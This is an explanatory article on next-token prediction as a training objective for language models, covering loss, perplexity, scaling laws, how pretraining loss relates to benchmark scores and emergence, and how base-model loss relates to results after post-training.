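# Next-token prediction as a proxy for what developers want from language models

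## What is next-token prediction, and why do developers train on it?

Next-token prediction is the task on which developers first train large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. During this first phase, called pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous collection of existing text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Most developers want systems that solve problems, tell the truth and help people, and they use prediction as a proxy for these goals, meaning a quantity that they optimise or measure in place of the one that matters.

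### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. GPT-2, described in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* explains how Radford, Wu and colleagues built it. Computers store text as bytes, using one byte per letter in plain English. The researchers started with the 256 possible values of a byte and merged sequences that often occur together, so a common word becomes a single token and a rare one becomes several.

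At each position the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The chain rule of probability then gives the probability of a whole text of n tokens:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact. It also makes it practical to assign probabilities to whole texts, as Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to list. Using the rule, a model only has to produce 50,000 probabilities for any given context, one for each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats.

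The pretraining loss, or cross-entropy loss, is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token:

L = −(1/n) × Σₜ ln p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

A token that the model gave a probability of 100% adds nothing to the sum, one given 50% adds 0.69, one given 1% adds 4.6, and one given 0% would make the loss infinite. These figures use the natural logarithm, so the loss is measured in nats. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8.

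Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and treat each of its six words as one token. Two imaginary models give the words these probabilities:

| Next token | Model A: probability | Model A: −ln | Model B: probability | Model B: −ln |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.05 | 2.996 | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| capital | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.002 | 6.215 |
| of | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
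| Australia | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| is | 0.20 | 1.609 | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| Canberra | 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Sum | | 22.11 | | 15.09 |

Dividing by six gives model A a loss of 3.68 and a perplexity of about 40, and model B a loss of 2.51 and a perplexity of about 12. More than half of B's advantage comes from the last word, the only one that depends on a fact about Australia. But the loss is a plain average, so the same advantage could have come from other words. If model B instead gave "capital" 14% and "Canberra" only 1%, its loss would be the same.

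Losses per token are hard to compare between models that cut text up differently, since longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions. Researchers therefore often report bits per byte, for which *Byte Language Models* (2026) has the conversion:

bits per byte = (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

The Canberra sentence has 36 bytes, so model A scores 0.89 and model B scores 0.60. *Parameter Golf* (2026) defines this score as the number of bits per byte that a compression program would need to encode the text using the model's predictions.

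Bits per byte puts scores into a common unit, but the scores still depend partly on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Many papers treat the measure as independent of the tokeniser, and *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) explains why that is not quite right. If a model spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens averaging 2.4 bytes each (the figures come from *Parameter Golf*), every token takes 10 bits, or 4.2 bits per byte. With 8,192 tokens averaging 3.7 bytes, every token takes 13 bits, or 3.5 bits per byte. The second model has the better score, although neither has learned anything.

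### The best possible predictor

What would a model with the lowest possible loss look like? Let P be the distribution of the text and Q the distribution that the model gives. Over texts x from P, the expected loss on a whole text is the average of −ln Q(x). Rewrite −ln Q(x) as −ln P(x) + ln(P(x)/Q(x)), average the two parts separately, and the result is

expected loss = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

where H(P) = −Σ P(x) ln P(x) and KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). The first term is the entropy of the text: the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows exactly how often each text occurs. No change to the model can lower it. The second is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the text. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the text distribution, with every continuation as frequent as it is in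 the text.

Suppose that in some body of text, "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 70% of the time and by "Sydney", a common mistake, 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61 on that token, which is the entropy of the distribution and therefore the lowest loss possible. A better-informed model that gives "Canberra" 99% and "Sydney" 1% is closer to the truth, but its expected loss is 1.39 because the loss measures only how well predictions match the text. As Aboulalaâ puts it, high probability means typical, not correct. No term in the objective refers to the world or to usefulness. Training favors true predictions only to the extent that the text is true, so where writers are mostly right, the ideal predictor is mostly right too.

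KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. In the example, KL(P‖Q) is 0.78 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.31. Training minimises KL(P‖Q), which weights each continuation by how often people write it, and so heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to anything people write. As a result, the model gives some probability to mistakes and rare styles along with everything else.

In practice, the developer has only the training corpus, which is a sample from P. A table of every text in the corpus with its frequency would fit that sample perfectly but give any new text a probability of zero. A neural network avoids this problem because it represents similar contexts in similar ways, so what it learns from one context carries over to similar ones that are not in the corpus.

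### Forecasting the loss

No real model's loss gets as low as the entropy of text, but the size of the gap is surprisingly predictable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, as long as the other factors do not limit it. Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Developers then increasingly forecast the loss of large models by fitting a curve to much smaller training runs. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested the trend over two more orders of magnitude of computation with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2, and saw at most a slight departure from it.

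The form in common use today comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind (the formula itself goes back to Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of the text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, however long the model trains, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together, these last two terms make up the KL divergence in the earlier identity.

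Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and could not reproduce the fit. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding in the published exponents added further error. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. An E of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, so even a perfect predictor would be, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. That figure is an extrapolation for one tokeniser and one mix of text, and it can differ for others.

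Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its own law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. For a model with those parameter and token counts, the formula gives 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00. The two models needed roughly the same amount of computation, but Gopher had too many parameters and too little data. More than nine-tenths of either loss is the floor E, so the losses of good models differ only slightly. These small differences can still matter, as Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

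The scaling law is a regularity with no agreed explanation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) lists the reason for the power law as an open question, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes. The early studies also disagreed on how to divide additional computation between model size and data. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by a factor of a little over three.

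More recent work suggests that much of the trouble comes from poorly tuned small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of settings, such as learning rate, they tried at each model size. They could not estimate a scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations, but with 256 they got an accurate one from models as small as 4 million parameters. They still warn that small errors compound in extrapolation. The forecasts seem good enough for planning a training run if developers have tuned the small models well.

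### Why developers chose this objective

Next-token prediction has a conveniently forecastable loss, but developers also train on it partly because data for anything else is so expensive. Before GPT-2, the usual way to build a language system was to train it on labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues wrote that each new task typically needed thousands to hundreds of thousands of these examples. For a task like critiquing a short story, such a collection is hard to assemble even once. Next-token prediction needs no added labels, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in the text.

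Ordinary text also contains tasks that nobody deliberately put there. Radford and colleagues found sentences in the web pages used to train GPT-2 that quote a French phrase and then explain it in English. A model has to translate the French to predict the English explanation well.

Next-token prediction also provides a lot of training signal per text. A labelled review may provide only one bit of feedback, positive or negative, however long it is. A text of a thousand tokens provides a thousand predictions to correct, and the transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, computes all of them in a single pass. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens.

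Developers train on next-token prediction partly because predicting text well can require skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) concede in *The Persona Selection Model* that developers such as Anthropic do not ultimately want predictive models, but they defend the choice with an example in which a page asks "What is 347 × 28?" and begins a worked solution. A model that has learned only what arithmetic looks like can predict the layout, but it has to spread its probability over many digits where the answer goes. A model that can multiply puts nearly all of its probability on 9,716, so its loss is lower. Similarly, predicting the moves of many different chess games requires knowing the rules of chess.

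Radford and colleagues made the argument more formal. Once a labelled task is written out as text, training on it uses the same objective as next-token prediction, but only on the tokens of the answer. A model that reached the true minimum over all the tokens would therefore also be at the minimum for the answers. The argument doesn't show that training can reach that minimum in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labels.

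Results suggested that next-token prediction was a sound choice of training objective. On one test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 did about as well as three of the four baseline systems, without the 127,000 training examples those systems had used. GPT-3 scored 71.2% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA with only some examples in its prompt. It did better than earlier models that had trained on the task and, like GPT-3, could not look anything up.

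Even so, Brown and colleagues doubted that prediction alone would be enough. They noted that the objective weights every token equally, regardless of importance, which is why "capital" could stand in for "Canberra" in the toy example. They also thought that a useful assistant might be better understood as taking actions towards a goal than as making predictions. They suggested learning the objective from people or adding reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own outputs and makes those that earn a higher reward more likely.

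### Objective and measure

A base model is a model that has been through pretraining and no further training. Given a question, it continues the text as a document containing that question might continue, which may or may not produce an answer. Post-training is all the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, using demonstrations, preferences or rewards, and it turns a base model into an assistant.

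Developers use next-token loss in two ways that are easy to confuse. It is the objective that training lowers by changing the model's parameters. Developers also measure it on text outside the training set to compare finished models, choose between designs and decide whether a larger run is worth the money. Kaplan and colleagues used it in both ways. Hoffmann and colleagues could use the training loss to estimate the test loss because they trained their models on less text than the corpus contained.

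The two uses of next-token loss, as a measure and as a training objective, can fail independently. It fails as a measure when it ranks models in the wrong order. This can happen when the test text was in the training data. Brown and colleagues left out four Wikipedia-based tests because GPT-3's training data contained all of them, and a low loss could have come from memory. The ranking can also depend on the choice of text. Chinchilla had fewer bits per byte than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but Jurassic-1, a model from another company, beat Chinchilla on mathematics problems and on chat logs from a technical forum. Next-token loss fails as an objective when the model that would minimise it is not the model developers want, and better test text doesn't fix that.

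A lower average loss over all tokens does not necessarily mean that a model solves more problems, because the improvement may be in tokens that no task depends on. As a training objective, next-token prediction teaches a model to produce likely text, which can differ from the behaviour developers want, and more parameters and more data do not close this gap. A model with zero KL divergence on the text about Australia would still name Sydney as the capital three times in ten.

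## How closely does lower pretraining loss track better task performance?

Chinchilla had a slightly lower loss than Gopher and a much better score on MMLU, but one pair of models can't show how closely loss tracks ability. Researchers have since compared loss with scores on downstream tasks for thousands of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Downstream tasks are tasks outside pretraining that measure what a model can do. Among models trained on the same text, loss tracks ability closely, especially when scores are averaged over many tasks. It predicts much less well how the score on a single task will change, and comparing losses can be misleading when the models were trained on different text.

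### Models trained on the same text

Du, Zeng and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokeniser and architecture, and varied only model size and the number of training tokens. They tested the models on 12 datasets, six in each language, covering trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, pronoun reference, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

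In their main experiment, Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on about three trillion tokens each and tested a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted score against loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model late in training scored about the same as a large model early in training if their losses were equal. On TriviaQA, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always came with a higher score. Another 28 models, each trained from scratch on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, showed the same pattern. They also read points off the published graphs for Meta's LLaMA models, and these mostly shared a curve too, except early in the training of the largest model.

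The pattern was different on four of the 12 datasets: MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On these, the models stayed near the level of random guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved steadily. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this tokeniser and this mixture of text. But the pattern illustrates a general problem for forecasting, because a developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 would have seen no sign of the improvement to come.

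Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to turn the relation into a formula. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text called C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. For models trained on the same collection, the average share of wrong answers over a set of tasks followed

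Err(L) = ε − k e^(−γL)

where L is the loss on a fixed sample of C4 and the researchers fitted ε, k and γ to the data. The slope of this curve is kγe^(−γL), which grows as L falls. A given reduction in loss therefore removes more errors from a good model than from a poor one, which helps to explain why small differences between the losses of good models can matter so much.

Gadre and colleagues then used their smaller models to predict the error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, which needed 20 times as much computation. The table shows how far off each prediction was, as a percentage of the true error rate. HellaSwag tests models on choosing the most plausible continuation of a described event, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA on answering school science questions, and LAMBADA on predicting the last word of a passage.

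| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 0.14% | 79.58% | 28.96% | 15.01% | 16.80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 25.73% | 5.21% | 14.39% | 8.44% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 81.96% | 26.06% | 16.55% | 1.92% |

A miss of 80% is very large. If a model got 30% of the questions wrong, the forecast would have been 54% or 6%. The misses on single tasks seem to have largely cancelled out in the average. Gadre and colleagues also made the average easier to predict by keeping only 17 of 46 tasks, those on which at least one small model had beaten chance by ten points. When they left a single 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the miss for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, so the smallest misses in the table are probably partly due to luck.

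Bits per byte measures compression as well as prediction, so the same relation can be described as one between compression and benchmark scores, as Huang and colleagues did in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho count that paper among several studies in which scores were roughly linear in some simple transformation of the loss.

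What determines the curve? Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated this with over 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one design choice at a time and looked at whether the new models landed on the old curve. Their measure of task performance was the loss on the correct answer, given the question. If L_x is a model's loss on general text and L_y its loss on the answers, then

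L_y ≈ K (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

This is a shifted power law, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues proposed in 2024 after studying a single architecture. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus could reach on the text and on the answers, and the researchers fitted K and κ. As the loss on text approaches E_x, the loss on answers approaches E_y. With κ = 1 the relation is a straight line, and with a larger κ the loss on answers falls quickly at first and more slowly near E_y.

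Changing the training corpus moved the curve a lot. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile moved it slightly. Replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, made very little difference. The tokeniser had a minor effect, and model size, context length and optimiser settings had little or none. The one exception was a group of published models that strayed from the curve although they had the same training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models reuse their input layer's parameters in their output layer, but they did not test the idea.

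Even when two losses are smoothly related, the model may be unable to do the task. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Mamba's loss on the correct answers followed the power law as well as it did elsewhere, but Mamba never did better than random guessing.

### Single tasks and different corpora

Lourie, Hu and Cho examined the results that Gadre and colleagues had published for all 46 of their tasks. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to fit a simple formula. Among the other 28, some scores got worse as the loss fell, some rose and fell, some scattered widely, some showed no trend, and some stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

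The 39% figure comes from fairly small models. Gadre and colleagues had set aside most of the 46 tasks, including MMLU, because their small models did too poorly on them. Some of the irregular curves would probably look more regular if they extended to better models. But this doesn't help a developer who wants to forecast a large model and has only small ones. The tasks were also standard ones that nobody had picked for being difficult to predict.

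Lourie, Hu and Cho also examined how the choice of validation text affects the relationship between loss and task performance. Models trained on different corpora have training losses on different text, so a fair comparison needs a common validation text. With the loss measured on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same curve on HellaSwag. With the loss measured on a collection of code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared far better at HellaSwag than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering benchmark, changing the validation text from C4 to code changed which training corpus looked better, from RedPajama to C4.

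The HellaSwag and CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons, and only the losses changed. C4 consists of filtered English web pages, so a model trained on it probably predicts code poorly, even if it follows conversations well. Its high loss on code makes its conversational score look surprisingly good.

Whether a task looks predictable can also depend on the models and the format of the test. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared the same tasks in a second large set of models, which Magnusson and colleagues had trained for a 2025 study. On CommonsenseQA, the scores of Gadre's models went up and down as the loss fell, while those of Magnusson's models followed a clean curve. The two groups had formatted the task differently, and Gadre's version had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Gadre's models showed a trend but Magnusson's did not, because their losses covered too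 narrow a range.

### One curve for each corpus

A year later, two of these researchers, Nicholas Lourie and Kyunghyun Cho, seemed to contradict all of this. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues write that loss "fully captures capability" if the training data stays the same, which they call the perplexity–capability correspondence.

The two findings are compatible. Write a model's score on a task as

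score = g(L)

where g is a curve that depends on the training corpus. The correspondence requires only that such a curve exists. Two models trained on the same corpus with the same loss then have the same score, even if one is a transformer and the other is not. Forecasting requires more. It needs g to have a simple shape, so that its values at high losses reveal its values at low ones. A curve that is flat down to a loss of 2.2 and then climbs satisfies the correspondence but is useless for forecasts from above 2.2. A curve on which scores fall as the loss improves would satisfy it too. Changing the corpus replaces g with a different curve, and then a lower loss need not mean a higher score even if both curves are perfectly smooth.

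A developer choosing between two architectures for one fixed corpus can pick the one that reaches a given loss with less computation, without forecasting any task score, because whatever abilities come with that loss will also take less computation to reach. Lourie and colleagues tested this reasoning on the question of whether a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the network's numbers in a stable range, should go before or after each block. They trained models of 4 to 134 million parameters in both designs. On a few easy tasks such as ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs, and putting the layers before the block, now the standard choice, gave lower loss. They acknowledge that this method cannot be used to choose between two corpora.

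"Fully" is probably too strong. Lourie and colleagues checked only small models and a few easy tasks. They took the idea from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured loss on correct answers, not accuracy. The best evidence on accuracy still comes from Du and colleagues, who used one corpus and one architecture. Noisy tasks are also a problem for the claim, though some of the noise comes from the tests themselves. On a test of 250 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 50% will typically score about three points too high or too low by chance. Models with equal loss can also perform differently after further training.

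It is also unclear how much the training data can change before lower loss stops tracking better task performance. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) extended a limited corpus by repeating or paraphrasing it, and report that improvements in validation loss still carried over to benchmarks. However, Du and colleagues cite earlier work by Shin and colleagues in which a change of corpus could leave a model with low perplexity but poor at learning from examples in its prompt. Reusing the same documents seems fairly harmless, but switching to different ones is riskier.

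### Why scores move unevenly

Part of the irregularity comes from averaging. Suppose that one token in 1,000 decides whether a model can do a certain kind of problem, such as the digit at which a calculation usually goes wrong. Raising the probability of that token from 0.5 to 0.99 nearly doubles the model's chance of getting it right. The average loss falls by

ln(0.99/0.5) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0007 nats

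This is about a fortieth of the gap in loss that the scaling formula gives between Chinchilla and Gopher. If a model multiplied the probability it gives each correct token by 1.0007, its loss would fall by the same amount, but no user would notice a probability rising from 50% to about 50.03%.

Scoring can exaggerate changes as well as hide them. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one. Take an answer of ten tokens and a model that gives each correct token the same probability, given the correct tokens before it. If the model draws its answer at random from its own distribution, the chance of a perfect answer is that probability to the power of ten:

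| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of a perfect answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.90 |

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer that counts as correct only if every token is right. Raising the model's probability for each correct token from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.34 nats and barely changes the score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss by less than 0.1 nats and adds 55 points. For an answer of ℓ tokens with an average loss of L, the error rate is 1 − e^(−ℓL), which is the formula of Gadre and colleagues with ε = k = 1 and γ = ℓ. As the loss falls, the score rises later and more steeply for longer answers.

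A multiple-choice question requires only one correct choice, but whether the model gets it right also depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question with four options where the correct one has a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the wrong options have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has the remaining 0.6. The loss on the correct answer is 0.92 in both cases.

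The same effect can make a score go backwards while the loss on the correct answer steadily improves, as with these three imaginary models and one question:

| Model | Correct option | Loss on correct option | Strongest wrong option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.05 | right |
| Medium | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 | wrong |
| Large | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | right |

The medium model has learned what a plausible answer looks like, and the wrong option is plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in five families of real models. As computation increased, the probability of the wrong options tended to rise along with that of the correct one. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude.

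They also measured how much predictability is lost at each step of the scoring. For every question in ARC-Challenge, they computed the correlation between the amount of training computation and the model's result. When the result was the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. When it was the probability of the correct answer relative to the other options, only about 40% did. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks. Averaging over many questions does not restore the lost predictability, because a shift of probability between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them was close to being the model's top choice.

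Larger or otherwise better-trained models can also do worse on a task even when noise and scoring aren't the cause. Researchers call worse performance from such models inverse scaling, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) documents cases of it. Suppose a prompt asks a model to repeat a famous proverb with a different last word. A model that predicts ordinary text better has learned the usual ending more firmly, so the same learning that lowers its loss also lowers its score on this task. Researchers have also found U-shaped curves, in which scores fall and then recover.

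### Is emergence an artefact of the metric?

Researchers have argued for years about the curves that stay flat and then rise. In 2022 Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric. As in the ten-token example, the probability of each correct token may improve steadily while the score on a test that requires a perfect answer stays near zero and then rises sharply.

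Du and colleagues tested this explanation on MMLU and C-Eval, using two metrics that change gradually. The first, the probability of the correct option, stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true values (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but only because the models were learning to spread their guesses evenly. Giving each of four options 25% produces a score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, and the models did not beat that until they crossed the threshold.

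This answers the argument about all-or-nothing scoring, at least for these two tests. Something relevant may still have been improving earlier. Both metrics depend on how the model divides its probability among the options, and Schaeffer and colleagues found in their 2024 study that this is the main reason scores are hard to predict. Switching to the Brier score did not restore predictability. The loss on the correct answer alone can fall smoothly throughout, as Mamba's did on ARC-Challenge.

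The format of a test could also help explain the threshold. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, note that models can answer with the letter of an option only once they have several billion parameters, while comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers measures progress at much smaller sizes. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues used a similar format for RACE, a reading test, and scores rose from the start. They think the results differ because MMLU is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer.

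Both sides are partly right. Something usually improves before a task score rises sharply, and a finer metric can sometimes reveal it. But on some tasks the ability to tell the right answer from the wrong ones appears late, and until it does, the model is of no use for answering questions, however much its loss on the right answers has fallen.

Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by loss instead of model size. Under their definition, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This explains why small models sometimes have abilities once thought to require large ones, since a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more data. Suppose, for illustration, that an ability appears at a loss of 2.2 and that loss follows the corrected Chinchilla formula. A model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 2.7 billion parameters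 to reach that loss, while one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 1.5 billion.

### Forecasting scores

If general loss is a poor guide to performance on a single task, developers can look for a better intermediate measure. Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on the task's correct answers. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to forecast the task performance of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on four trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on five trillion. Training all the small models took less than 1% of the computation used to train the two large ones.

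The forecast has two steps. The first predicts task loss from the number of parameters and tokens, using the same kind of formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used for pretraining loss. The second converts task loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve that is near chance at high losses and levels off at low ones. The researchers fitted this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints and added an artificial point at zero loss and perfect accuracy to stabilize the fit.

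On MMLU, HellaSwag and two other tests of common sense, the forecasts were within two points of the true accuracy for both large models. The average error over all eight tasks was about four points. The errors were largest on ARC-Challenge, at about 17% of the true accuracy, and both ARC tests had unusually large fluctuations between neighbouring checkpoints. Loss on general web text, the cruder measure, gave better forecasts for these two tests. The researchers also tried an intermediate loss that takes the wrong options into account, as the analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues might suggest. This made forecasts worse on several tasks, including MMLU, perhaps because the probabilities of wrong options are hard to forecast.

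Bhagia and colleagues found that skipping the intermediate step was a disaster, with average misses of more than 30 points. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to the opposite conclusion. At Apple they ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to the amount of training computation C:

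−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero. The formula produces an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%. Each time C grows enough to halve the right-hand side, Q rises to its square root, so an accuracy of 10% becomes 32%, then 56%, 75% and 87%. On 12 benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, the direct forecasts were off by 1.5 points on average. Two-step forecasts from the same data were off by 4.4 to 4.7 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute these larger misses to the second step magnifying errors from the first.

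Krajewski and colleagues forecast the performance of models that used at most 6.7 times as much computation as those in the fit. They also kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and left out small models that scored within five points of chance. Bhagia and colleagues' larger target model used about 200 times as much computation as their largest small model and had a far higher ratio of tokens to parameters. The direct formula may well be the better choice over short distances, but whether it would stay accurate over a 200-fold extrapolation is still unknown. Krajewski and colleagues warn that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of computation, which varies by task.

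A curve fitted directly to accuracy also depends on the training data, so a developer who changes the data mixture has to fit it again. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted accuracy on eight general tasks, but the models did no better than chance on mathematics and programming.

A third approach, from Hu, Pan and colleagues' *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), replaces the simple formula with a small neural network that forecasts how a model's scores will develop during a training run. Instead of the average loss, the network uses the model's scores so far and the separate probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of validation text. The researchers trained it on 144 published training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 corpora, with scores on 66 tasks. They then gave it the first fifth of new runs and had it forecast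 the rest. Its forecasts were off by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.6 points for the usual S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, even though they gave the curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. The network also picked the better of two models 77% of the time, against about 64% for the curve.

Hu and colleagues also trained one version of the network that was given only the average token probability and another that was given only past scores. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, the version with the average did worse than the version with past scores, which had no information about the validation text. On HellaSwag, the forecasts were off by 1.8 points with the average, 0.9 points with past scores alone and 0.5 points with the separate token probabilities. These results are the best evidence so far that averaging loses information that matters for tasks.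 However, the method needs scores from the first fifth of the run it is forecasting, so a developer has to start paying to train a large model before the forecast can begin.

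## What does a base model's loss say about the model after post-training?

Most of the scores compared with loss so far came from base models, but people usually use a model only after post-training, which changes its parameters. A lower loss usually still means a better starting point, but two base models with the same loss can become very different assistants, and sometimes a base model with a higher loss becomes a better assistant than one with a lower loss. Loss is an average over all tokens, and it doesn't show how well a model's abilities will survive a change to its parameters, or whether the model would find the right answer if it could try many times.

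### Equal loss, unequal results

In an early controlled study, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently after further training. They mostly used masked language models, which fill in a missing token using the text on both sides of it. They trained these on artificial text for which they knew the true probability of every token, so they could tell when a model had reached the lowest possible loss. They then trained the models further on classification tasks. Among models at or near the minimum loss, larger ones did better than smaller ones, and accuracy kept rising with more pretraining after the loss had stopped falling. A pretraining procedure designed to spoil later performance produced models that had the same loss but did worse on the tasks.

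Equally good predictors can differ in this way because the loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, while further training builds on the model's internal features. A look-up table of the correct probabilities would have the lowest possible loss, but when Liu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on those probabilities, it did worse than one trained on the internal features of a real network. Among models with equal loss, later performance was best predicted by flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly.

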